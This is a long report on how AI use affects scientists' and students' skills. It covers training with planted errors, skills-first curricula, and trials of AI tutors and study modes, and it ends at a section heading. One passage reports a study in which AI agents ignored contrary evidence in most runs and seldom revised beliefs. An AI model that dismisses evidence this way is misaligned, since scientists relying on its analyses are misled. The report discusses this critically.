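During ordinary airport screening, software on many X-ray machines occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was false. Screeners get immediate feedback and see threats more often than they would from real smuggling alone. People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

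Scientists who expect mistakes in a practice file will probably search it harder than they would an AI-generated analysis that looks finished, so practice scores are likely to overstate how well they catch errors in real work.

### Planting errors in AI-generated analyses

A laboratory could start with an AI-generated analysis that a specialist has already checked thoroughly. A colleague makes copies, plants up to three errors in each and records them. Some copies should contain no errors, so that people can't do well by objecting to everything. The errors should come from mistakes that AI tools have really made, or that experts in the field have warned about, as in these examples from earlier sections.

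| Planted error | Where it comes from | A check that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The central formula belongs to a different physical system | Schwartz's calculation with Claude | Work out a simple limit by hand |
| A large uncertainty is missing from a plot | The same project | Add up the sources of uncertainty again |
| A few identifiers point to the wrong papers | The intern's pipeline for summary statistics | Open a sample of papers, including oddly formatted ones |
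| Test data have leaked into the training data | A warning from Salatino and colleagues | Trace how the data were divided |
| A conductivity reading reflects the shape of the sample | The battery example from Bisht and colleagues | Repeat the measurement on a different shape |

Reviewers get a fixed time, without AI help, and must state what is wrong and how they know. The scorer counts the errors they find and the sound steps they wrongly reject. A debriefing then covers each missed error. Someone who never looked at the data split needs a better routine. Someone who looked and saw nothing odd needs to learn the method. Someone who noticed the problem but trusted the AI may need to see a few examples of AI output that is fluent but wrong. Each reviewer then gets a new case with the same type of error, and another a few months later.

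Group scores will be more reliable than individual ones. If a person finds 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. That interval is too wide for ranking colleagues, but combined results are good enough to show that a whole group keeps missing the same errors.

Planted errors can also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain, a technique that software engineers call error seeding. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors and find f real ones, the estimated total of real errors is

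N = f/c

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 0.6, and also find 9 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is 9/0.6 = 15, so about six remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of the real ones, the total is 30 and 21 remain.

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained scientists this way on AI-generated analyses and then tested them on new ones. Dratsch's study, in which radiologists read mammograms alongside deliberately wrong suggestions, was fairly similar, but it measured their errors and didn't try to reduce them.

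### Realism, expert time and lost records

People tend to plant errors they can think of, but the dangerous errors are often ones nobody anticipated. A collection built from old AI mistakes also goes out of date as models change. A group can keep it current by adding each new error it finds in real work, but the collection will still lack the errors the group has missed. Reviewers may also learn the specific errors in the collection, as pilots seem to learn their set manoeuvres.

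Building a case takes an expert who knows the analysis well enough to plant convincing errors in it. *Improving Home Care Safety Among Informal Caregivers Through Immersive Digital Simulation*, a 2026 medical paper, notes that more realistic simulation isn't necessarily more effective, so an altered notebook may do as well as a full mock project. An AI model could write the flawed versions cheaply, but someone would still have to confirm that each planted error is real and that the model hasn't introduced others. A hospital can compare these costs with the cost of an infection, but a laboratory rarely knows what a false result would have cost.

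Planted errors can also be mistaken for real findings. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal about once in 1.2 billion years. Before starting, they had removed every false signal on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others.

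A burst of noise at the exact moment of the supposed merger made them suspicious. They obtained non-public LIGO data from the channel that recorded the forces applied to the detector's mirrors and found the signal there. Somebody had injected it in 2007 and apparently cut it off too early. The injection never reached the lists, possibly because only one detector was running and searches at the time needed two.

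Fong's team could settle the question only because the equipment had kept its own record. A spreadsheet with planted errors has no such record. A colleague could reuse it years later, and an AI agent searching a shared drive could pick it up the same day. Laboratories should plant errors in separate copies, mark each file in a way that survives copying, and have someone outside the exercise keep a list of the errors. If they test people on live data, as LIGO did, they should also block publication until the person keeping the list has confirmed that every planted error has been removed.

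## Curricula that keep hands-on research

Exercises with planted errors help only people who already know roughly how an analysis should go. Most scientists learn this as students, by doing routine work. King notes that junior scientists learn by reading papers, writing code, preparing samples, inspecting data and drafting manuscripts, and AI agents can now do much of this work. Universities have to decide which of these tasks students should still do themselves, and for how long.

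### What routine work teaches

Zhang gives the example of difference-in-differences, a method from social science. To estimate the effect of a higher minimum wage, a researcher compares the change in employment in places that raised the wage with the change in places that didn't. The comparison is fair only if employment in both groups would have moved in parallel without the raise. The comparison gets harder when places raise the wage at different times, because early adopters can end up serving as the comparison group for later ones. A student who has worked through such a case by hand can see when AI-written code misapplies the test for parallel trends, while one who only knows how to run the software package can't.

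Much of the learning comes from mistakes. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* points out that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers without AI had to fix errors that the AI group did not encounter. This probably explains why the gap between the groups was widest in debugging.

Bisht and colleagues describe the impedance spectrum, which records how a battery material responds to alternating current at different frequencies. The spectrum combines the resistances of the material itself, the boundaries between its grains, and the electrical contacts, with no labels to distinguish them. Students learn to separate these contributions in the laboratory by measuring many samples, including some they have made badly.

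Bisht and colleagues also argue that people rarely ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that scientists acquire this habit over years of working with other researchers. AI agents may be poor examples of it. They cite an April 2026 study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Newer agents may do better.

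### Proposals to teach the skills first

In May 2026, Ke and colleagues published a *Nature Medicine* article on never-skilling, in work led by Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. According to Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, they describe three ways never-skilling can happen. Students may never develop their own clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to trust the AI, or they may stop monitoring their own thinking and fail to notice when they are unsure.

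Ke and colleagues propose training in three phases. Students first learn to reason without AI. They then learn how far to trust it, for example by correcting errors in AI-generated reports and comparing their own results with and without it. They use AI in supervised clinical work only in the third phase. In *AI In Dental Education*, Barry Quinn adds a way to test each phase, starting with oral exams and X-ray readings with the AI switched off. In the final phase, examiners would assess what a student contributes beyond the AI's output, such as an understanding of what the patient wants. Quinn would still keep some tests without AI in that phase.

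The Next Web reports that Ke and colleagues acknowledge there is no direct evidence from medical training. They rely on learning theory and on early studies outside medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes one of the theories, the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps a beginner can become redundant or disruptive once the learner has a mental framework for the subject. This is weak support for keeping AI away from beginners. If beginners need more guidance than experts, a good explanation from an AI might help them, and the theory counts against AI only where AI replaces their thinking.

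In *Build expertise first*, Krishnan (2026) makes a similar proposal for doctoral students. Krishnan, who co-directs PhD programmes at the University of Colorado Anschutz, distinguishes automating a procedure from automating the reasoning behind it. Statistical software runs a test, but the researcher still has to choose the test and check its assumptions. Generative AI can choose the test, write the code, interpret the result and draft the paper. Students then face a severe form of the validator's dilemma, because they do not yet have the expertise to check the AI's work.

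The distinction is less sharp than Krishnan suggests. Ordinary software already lets people skip the reasoning, as with Zhang's student who only knows how to run the package, although AI lets them skip much more of it.

Krishnan proposes letting students use AI for a task once they can do it alone, explain their reasoning and catch their own errors. *Expertise Before Augmentation* (2026), a summary of the proposal, mentions a companion guide that applies the principle separately to coding, data analysis, writing, reading and making figures. Going task by task makes sense because someone can be skilled at one task and a beginner at another, but it also means that researchers have to work unaided again whenever they learn a new method.

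A skills-first curriculum could also have students run experiments and reproduce known results, even where a model can already predict the outcome. Known results let students check their own work. If they measure a conductivity half the published value, they have to find out why rather than treat the discrepancy as a discovery. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the related point that physicists can only teach machines to analyse data properly if they know how to do it themselves.

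### The case for teaching AI from the start

Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, thinks many doctoral students use AI too little. *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (Andrews, 2026) describes three possible futures. If models become better than people at every intellectual task, what students learn now will hardly matter, so they should plan for the other two. In the second, models excel at coding, writing and proofs but stay weak at judgement and choosing problems, which makes people who are good at those two things more valuable. In the third, which Andrews considers implausible, progress levels off, but today's tools still change how economists work. In both of these cases, standards for hiring and tenure will rise as researchers produce more, and students who don't keep up will be at a disadvantage.

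This is a good argument for learning to use AI during a doctorate, but a weaker one for starting with it. Andrews also calls auditing a model's output a core skill and says finding its errors can require expertise. The notes were originally for Andrews's own doctoral students, mostly econometrics specialists, who already had some of that expertise.

Some educators introduce AI early. At the University of Cincinnati's medical school, students do AI-based exercises from their first year. Laurah Turner, who leads the work there, told Cottingham that researchers have not yet done the studies needed to compare the approaches.

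Two proposals from physics would introduce AI early while keeping older skills. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) recommends a short AI workshop for every student in the first term and continued teaching of experimental design. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) would put AI into the real coding and analysis tasks that particle physicists train on. It also warns that working code is now weaker evidence that a student understands the choices behind it.

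*NuPaD* (2026), a proposal for teaching subatomic physics, suggests that students hand routine obstacles such as debugging to AI so they can concentrate on theory and experimental design. Debugging looks like a poor choice, because the participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in that skill.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes a more careful plan. Students would briefly work through a method by hand, then direct AI agents and practise finding planted errors. The paper notes that nobody makes physics students build their own fast Fourier transform, the standard algorithm for splitting a signal into frequencies. But it concedes that brief manual work may not be enough, since pilots' flying skills decayed despite far more training.

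Zhicheng Lin and Aamir Sohail's *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* gives the most detailed account of what AI teaching should contain. The first of its "meta-skills", strategic direction, means deciding what to delegate and writing a good request. A student might ask for four fundamentally different experimental designs and the weaknesses of each, instead of accepting the first suggestion. Critical discernment means finding the flaws in an answer that sounds authoritative. Systematic calibration means using one's own expertise to decide whether to accept the answer, change it or try again.

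Lin and Sohail write that successful use of AI depends critically on existing expertise in the subject, and that non-experts consistently miss subtle but fundamental errors. They do not argue that AI should come first, so their framework could serve as the later part of a skills-first curriculum. The disagreement is over whether students can learn to check an analysis while an AI does it, or must first do several themselves. No trial has compared the two approaches in doctoral training.

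Etingof (2026) argues in *Use of AI in mathematical research* that beginners should do their exercises without AI, because using it would be like training for a marathon on a motorcycle. In research, they may use it freely if they check and understand everything and can explain it on the spot. AI can even help them learn more, because they can quickly generate enough examples to test a conjecture. Researchers often skipped this step when working out examples took too long.

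### What students learn in physics laboratories

The skills-first proposals assume that hands-on work teaches something students couldn't learn more cheaply another way. Bretz (2019), in *Evidence for the Importance of Laboratory Courses*, notes that chemists treat this as obvious. One early study found that students scored better on material covered in both the laboratory and the textbook than on material covered only in the textbook. Students also scored higher the more years had passed since their laboratory course, which is hard to attribute to the course itself. Bretz says the study would not meet today's standards for publication.

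Physicists have tested the assumption more rigorously. *Measuring the impact of an instructional laboratory* (Wieman and Holmes, 2015) covered two large introductory courses in which about a third of the students also took an optional laboratory course. *Value added or misattributed?* (Holmes, Olsen and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to nine courses at three US universities, with nearly 3,000 students. The laboratories were meant to reinforce the lectures, so the researchers looked at final exam scores in the lecture courses.

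Students who chose the laboratory tended to be stronger to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers compared each student's score on exam questions that a laboratory session had covered (L) with the same student's score on the other questions (N). The benefit of the laboratory is then

B = average of (L − N) for laboratory students − average of (L − N) for everyone else

Suppose laboratory students average 74% on the covered topics and 70% on the rest, while the others average 66% and 63%. The laboratory students score well above the others on both, but they do 4 points better on the covered topics than on the rest, and the other students do 3 points better, so the estimated benefit is only 4 − 3 = 1 percentage point.

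The actual benefit across the nine courses was 0.24 ± 0.67 percentage points. If the second figure is one standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.6. The result was similar for conceptual questions that required no calculation, at −0.62 ± 1.58. In some of these courses, the laboratory took up two of the six weekly teaching hours.

The formula would miss any benefit that spread evenly across the course, such as greater motivation, because such a benefit would raise L and N together. Holmes and colleagues think a benefit of this kind is unlikely, partly because other studies found that students' attitudes to experimental physics got worse during such courses. The exams also didn't test whether students could run an experiment.

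In *Introductory physics labs*, Holmes and Wieman (2018) interviewed 32 students to look for an explanation. The students had taken laboratory courses and then spent a summer doing research. They said that the only thinking they did in the structured laboratories was analysing data and working out whether they could finish in time. For everything else they followed instructions, which sometimes specified which buttons to press. In their summer research they did almost everything an experimental physicist does except set the goal, and they had time to get stuck and try again.

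Holmes and Wieman therefore favour laboratories that teach experimentation rather than lecture content. In one exercise, students compare the period of a pendulum released at two different angles. Textbooks usually say that the period doesn't depend on the angle, and the students' first measurements seem to agree. The instructor then tells them to reduce their uncertainty but lets them decide how.

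The mathematics shows why this takes some thought. For moderate angles,

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ is the release angle in radians. Going from 10 to 20 degrees lengthens the period by about 0.6%, or 0.009 seconds for a pendulum that takes 1.5 seconds to swing back and forth. A student with a stopwatch might be off by 0.1 seconds, which would completely hide the difference. Timing 20 swings together cuts the error to 0.005 seconds per swing, and averaging ten such runs cuts it to about 0.0016. The difference is then nearly four times its own uncertainty. (This ignores the gradual shrinking of the swings.) Students have to decide whether to trust their data over the textbook, and then find out whether air resistance or a mistake could explain the result.

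According to Holmes and Wieman, students kept thinking this way in the following year's laboratory course, even though it was a traditional one. Stein, Smith and colleagues, in *Direct Measurement of the Impact of Teaching Experimentation in Physics Labs*, compared experimentation laboratories with traditional ones. Students in the experimentation laboratories worked more like experts and had more expert-like attitudes, and these benefits lasted over the next two semesters. Exam scores did not differ. Wieman and Holmes (2015), in *Measuring the Impact of Introductory Physics Labs on Learning*, had also found that adding modelling and experimental design to a laboratory course made no difference to exam scores.

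These results support hands-on training mainly as a way to learn experimental judgement. For teaching concepts, Holmes considers computer simulations at least as good as physical equipment, and students can use them cheaply at home. The evidence comes from undergraduates, and Holmes and Wieman developed some of the laboratories they recommend, so results from other groups would be useful.

The findings also affect how students should reproduce known results. Following a published protocol step by step is much like the work in the laboratories that added nothing measurable. The pendulum students also reach a result physicists already know, but they have to work out how to get there. A good exercise therefore tells students what to reproduce and lets them work out the method. It would also have to exclude AI, since an assistant could explain the pendulum effect and plan the measurements in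 seconds. However, *Design and Initial Evaluation of a Photovoltaics-focused Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* (2026) notes that physics courses often give step-by-step instructions for confirming a result the instructor already knows.

### A sample first year

The table sketches a first doctoral year in a laboratory that studies solid battery materials. Students may always ask colleagues for help and use textbooks, manuals and ordinary statistics software.

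| Months | Work without AI | Use of AI | What shows readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Make samples of a well-studied material and try to match its published conductivity, without a step-by-step protocol | None | The student gets close to the published value and can explain the remaining gap |
| 4–6 | Write the analysis code for those measurements and draft a short report | Comments on the finished draft | The student analyses an unfamiliar data set alone, defends each choice aloud and catches any slips |
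| 7–9 | Plan and carry out a measurement with no published answer | An agent repeats analyses the student has already done, and the student explains every difference | The student finds most planted errors in AI-generated analyses and rejects few sound steps |
| 10–12 | Start learning a second technique | Coding and analysis for methods the student has mastered | The student designs a check that could have proved an AI-assisted result wrong |

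The six months without AI analysis are a guess. JRaviLab, a Colorado research group, is much stricter. In its *LLM use guidelines for research trainees*, the lab tells trainees to build their core skills without AI for the first one to three years. It also advises against using AI for any coding task they have done alone fewer than 5 to 10 times, or any writing task they have done fewer than 10 to 20 times. Counts like these are easy to follow, but a performance standard better accommodates people who learn at different speeds. Most of the residents who learned lumbar punctures passed after three hours of training, while a few needed longer.

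The main drawback is the time it takes students. Suppose the year covers five tasks, that students do each one five times unaided, and that each attempt takes two days instead of half a day with AI. The unaided work takes 50 days instead of 12.5, and the extra 37.5 days are about 17% of a 220-day working year. Some of the work will produce results the group can use, but this is still a lot to ask of a student under pressure to publish.

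Supervisors also need 35 hours per student: one hour of feedback on each of the 25 attempts and two hours for each of five readiness tests. Letting students use AI doesn't remove this burden. The University of Sydney's *Adapting HDR supervision practice at the speed of trust with generative AI* suggests that supervisors regularly go through key paragraphs with doctoral students, comparing the AI's draft with the student's revision. The need for supervision also limits how far such training can spread. Samsonau and Pearce (2026), in *The Research Guide*, point out that most research training outside doctoral programmes pairs one mentor with a few students, and that schools can't grade research judgement against an answer key. They want a new profession of trained research mentors.

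Materials may be a smaller obstacle. Teaching laboratories need expensive equipment and space, but Wieman and Holmes's course added modelling and experimental design without changing its apparatus. Students who spend several weeks on one experiment have time to revise their methods, but they cover fewer topics.

### Rules in force in 2025 and 2026

Existing rules restrict AI use more in writing than in analysis. The University of Maryland's *INTERIM Policy on Generative/Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage for Graduate Students* (2026), which covers its psychology department, requires students to write the first drafts of theses and dissertations without AI. They must disclose any AI-generated text or code and check that each line of code does what they intend. The department also wants limits on AI in comprehensive exams, which test whether students have mastered their field, but leaves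 the details to each area of psychology.

Whether a thesis student may use AI to write analysis code, choose a statistical method or interpret results is up to the supervisor and the thesis committee. A student in a permissive group could therefore write every sentence of a thesis without ever having analysed data alone. The rule on checking code helps only if the student has learned enough to check it. (The department followed its own disclosure rule. It reports using Claude Opus 4.7 for part of the policy and prints the prompts in an appendix.)

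Courses can apply the skills-first principle more directly because they have exams. Misir (2026) describes redesigned programming, algorithms, databases and machine learning courses at Duke Kunshan University, where students must show they know the foundations before they can use AI tools. The university has also added a short course on designing algorithms together with language models. Radboud University's *Generative AI and research integrity* (2025) sets a stricter default for research, which is not to use generative AI unless it can be done honestly, scrupulously, transparently, independently and responsibly, though it's hard to say what would break that rule.

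Individual research groups make many of these decisions. Blekhman's *You need to make AI guidelines for your lab* adopts Krishnan's principle for one group because universities weren't giving clear guidance, and argues that students lack the experience to know where to draw the line. Chatziioannou's *A usage guide for AI in a (my) research group* (2026) offers general guidelines and deliberately avoids strict rules with consequences. Two students in the same department can therefore receive quite different training, and readers of their theses may not be able to tell which of them can work without AI.

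## AI assistants designed to teach their users

Rules can limit when students use AI, but designers can also change the tools so that people who ask for help still do the part of the work that builds skill. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish mathematics trial worked this way. The table lists six ways to design such tools.

| Design choice | What the user has to do | Example from data analysis |
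|---|---|---|
| Attempt before help | Commit to an answer before seeing the tool's | Choose a statistical test |
| Hints instead of answers | Work out the remaining steps | Fix a poor fit after a pointer to the outliers |
| Questions about the user's reasoning | Justify a choice, or notice that they can't | Explain why the measurements are independent |
| Feedback on the user's own work | Produce a full attempt and then revise it | Correct their own code after comments |
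| Help that fades with skill | Do more of the task each time | Check assumptions without a reminder |
| A visible record of who did what | Notice how much they have handed over | See that the tool chose four of the last five tests |

### Tests of the separate designs

Making people work alone before they can use an AI tutor can reduce how much they learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study economics for a test. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Some had the tutor throughout, while others had to read alone for ten minutes first. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the study, those who had to wait scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who had the tutor throughout. However,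 reading a textbook for ten minutes differs from attempting a problem first, because it doesn't require students to commit to an answer that could be wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing", in which the interface makes people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI explained its advice, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. The experiment did not test what people could do afterwards without the AI.

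The most striking result for a tutor that leaves the reasoning to students comes from a physics trial with 194 undergraduates, which Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around solving problems together. Machine Herald (2026) puts the tutor's advantage at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the tests came straight after the lessons, so the advantage may not have lasted. The trial also compared the tutor with a class, not a plain chatbot, so it can't show that holding back answers produced the gain.

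AI tutors can also match human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the company Eedi, reports a small trial with 165 British pupils. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and changed any they wouldn't have sent themselves. Pupils who got these messages later solved 66.2% of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone.

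Asking users about their reasoning has had mixed results. Participants in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found a session more interesting (by 0.38 SD) when the tutor asked questions than when it only explained. But in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people writing mathematics problems took about twice as long to revise them after questions as after direct advice. Richardson and colleagues describe a small study in which users of a chatbot that answered everything scored higher on an immediate test than users of one that asked questions, because most of the second group disengaged.

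Feedback on users' own attempts has produced a large gain in empathic communication, a skill far from science. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 adults to comfort an AI model playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job. Each person had three four-minute conversations. Between them, some people got comments from an AI coach, some watched two short videos, some got both and the rest got neither. The coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26.

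The coach gave no help during the conversations, so the scores reflect what people could do alone a few minutes after coaching. Participants rarely copied its suggested sentences. However, the scores came from another AI model, which rewarded the same six behaviours that the coach taught. Human raters mostly agreed with that model's choices when the scores were far apart. Participants also judged their own skill poorly. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding well, but the scorer agreed in only 9% of cases. A tool that waits for people to ask for feedback will therefore miss many who need it.

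Beginners may not know what to do when an AI assistant only asks them questions. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Directive feedback told students what to change, while reflective feedback only prompted them to think about their work. The odds that a student revised the work were about three times as high with directive feedback as with reflective feedback. Combining the two led to the most revisions, in 27.5% of cases, compared with 12.1%, apparently for reflective feedback alone. Revision rates don't measure learning, but a student who ignores a prompt to reflect will learn little from it.

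The evidence on fading help is thinner. In a five-month online course covered by The Hechinger Report, students whose tutor adjusted the difficulty of their problems did better on the final exam than those who got a fixed set, but the tutor didn't adjust how much help it gave. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a routine that required three correct answers in a row. The routine alone didn't improve scores on a delayed test. Adding AI help after mistakes produced only marginally significant gains, mostly on material the students had already practised.

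*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing learners a record of how much an AI assistant had contributed to their work. In the study, 704 adults practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants saw a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant", with a few sentences on what this meant for their practice. The record roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). The two groups with the record averaged about 66% on the final test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it.

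The record worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for full answers repeatedly. About as many people with the record asked for at least one full answer as people with the plain assistant. But after asking once, people with the record asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Some participants could instead earn more points by using less help. They used the assistant less often, but their test scores did not improve. The points had no cash value, so a real reward might work better.

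These results are promising but weak. The odds ratio for solving a test problem was 1.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.33, and it was statistically significant only because Maier and colleagues had planned a one-sided test. People who practised without AI scored 65%, so the record at best made practice with AI as good as practice without it.

### Field trials of AI tutors

Experiments that last an hour can't show whether people will keep using a teaching tool. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a longer trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Pupils in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard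 deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Only 5% of their conversations with Gemini focused on getting direct answers.

Stronger pupils gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial skill. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 SD, and a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD. The trial compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show whether plain Gemini would have done as well under the same teachers.

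*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where the main problem was that pupils hardly used it. Khanmigo was set up to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with Khan Academy exercises without AI. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Chalkbeat reports that many of the messages were off-topic or tried to get Khanmigo to give the answer.

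Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* emphasises the estimate for a full year of active participation, 0.14 SD. That estimate is useful for a school that can get its pupils to take part, but the lower figures are a better guide for one that only provides access.

University students have also gained from AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied technical subjects. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which a term later. The researchers compared scores on exams taken without AI with those from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) in the analysis by class and 0.32 SD in the analysis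 by student, although both confidence intervals begin just above zero.

Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the tool gave an answer. This is consistent with the case for attempt-first designs. However, the average class used its AI tools for three teaching purposes, and the trial was too small to show which of them helped. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. Close involvement by teachers could also explain why results were better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee.

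### Study modes

AI companies have built some of these designs into their general assistants. OpenAI offers Study Mode in ChatGPT, Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini and Anthropic offers Learning Mode in Claude. All three tend to ask guiding questions rather than give finished answers. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained such questions and only 2% gave a direct solution.

The Sierra Leone trial is good evidence that a study mode can work when a teacher runs the lesson. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered a similar trial with science pupils in India in August (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2026). Classroom trials don't measure how many people choose a study mode when nobody tells them to. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that voluntary take-up of new tools in education and development often stays around 5%.

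Students may barely use an AI tutor even when sessions are scheduled. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of an AI literacy tutor in two unnamed school districts. According to LA School Report, pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

### Research assistants that leave work to the scientist

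Most AI systems for research give scientists little practice in doing research. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sorted 19 such systems by the main way people can give them feedback. With seven, a person sets the goal and judges the finished product. Four mainly let people comment between phases, such as after the hypothesis and before the experiment. Only eight mainly let people discuss the plan or interrupt the work.

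Giving an AI system a way to consult the scientist isn't enough. Emami and colleagues gave an AI agent ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. The agent asked only once when its instructions encouraged it to seek feedback. When they required a question before every action, it asked 92 times, and its average score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without the tool. Each question got an automatic reply telling the agent to carry on, so the result doesn't show that involving people makes research worse. The experiment does suggest that designers have to decide in advance which decisions belong to the scientist.

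A tool for statistical analysis could do this by asking for a prediction and a choice of test. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a drug makes a type of cell grow wider. The student has four treated mice and four untreated ones, and has measured 25 cells from each. The tool then works through these steps:

1. Before showing any results, it asks how large a difference the student expects and which test to use. The student predicts about 1 micrometre and chooses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, on all 200 cells.
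2. It saves these answers and asks how many independent measurements the experiment contains.
3. The student keeps or changes the test. The tool runs the student's test next to its own.
4. The student explains in a sentence or two which test is right, and the tool comments on the explanation.
5. The tool records who chose the final test and who found any mistake.

Suppose the averages for the treated mice are 11.9, 11.6, 10.6 and 10.3 micrometres, and those for the untreated mice are 10.9, 10.6, 9.5 and 9.4. The difference between the groups is 1.0, as the student predicted. A t-test divides this by its standard error, a measure of how far the difference could vary by chance:

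t = difference / standard error

If cells from the same mouse vary with a standard deviation of 2 micrometres, the student's test, which treats all 200 cells as independent, gives a standard error of 0.29 and t = 3.4. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would appear in about one in a thousand experiments. But cells from the same mouse tend to resemble each other, and the student gave the drug to mice, not to individual cells. Comparing the eight mouse averages gives a standard error of 0.54 and t = 1.8. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 11% of the time, so the experiment is inconclusive.

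The prediction also helps the student check the tool. If the tool had misread a column and reported a difference of 10 micrometres, a student who expected 1 would have reason to look for an error. Committing to a test in advance makes it harder to pick whichever test gives the most impressive result.

Showing the two tests together matters because a beginner may not know how to act on a question alone, as in Alsaiari's trial. Once the student has identified the right unit in several data sets, the tool can ask the question only occasionally and without warning. If the steps take ten minutes for each of 200 analyses a year, they take about 33 hours in total, or 2% of a working year.

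This design can still teach students the wrong analysis. If the tool recommended testing the 200 cells and the student deferred to it, the student would learn a mistake (mis-skilling), and the record would make that mistake look sound. A laboratory should first try the tool on data sets for which a statistician has already determined the right analysis. No known trial has given scientists a research assistant of this kind and then measured what they could do without it.

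### Switching to a tool that answers

The main obstacle is that the student can paste the same data into another tool and get a finished analysis. The alternatives are cheap and can do far more than single tests. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) mentions a system that produced complete research papers for roughly $15 each. The Tennessee pupils had less freedom to switch tools, and many ignored the tutor.

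One response is to keep the full answer available but make people ask for it. Of the 137 people who had access to Maier's plain assistant, 39% (57% of those who used it) requested at least one complete answer. In the second fraction experiment, where the assistant gave answers more readily, 61% of those with access mainly wanted answers. The comparison is loose because the experiments recruited different people, and neither group faced a deadline. Still, a tool that never gives answers seems more likely to drive users away. Maier and colleagues also cite research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

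Another option is to teach people habits they can take from one tool to another. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) suggests short lessons that contrast asking an AI what to do next with proposing a solution, defending it and asking for criticism. These habits would help even with a tool that answers every question. But they may be hard to teach. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement* (2026) compared two AI tutors for programming students. Students who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding learned more, but neither tutor led more students to write them.

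Supervision is probably the most dependable solution, since a teacher or instructor was in charge in both of the more successful field trials. A laboratory could make the teaching version the default for techniques a student is still learning and allow ordinary assistants for everything else. Every few weeks, the supervisor could review the tool's record with the student. If an analysis appeared in a draft but not in the record, the student must have done it elsewhere, and the supervisor could ask the student to explain the choice of test on the spot.

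## Periodic tests of competence

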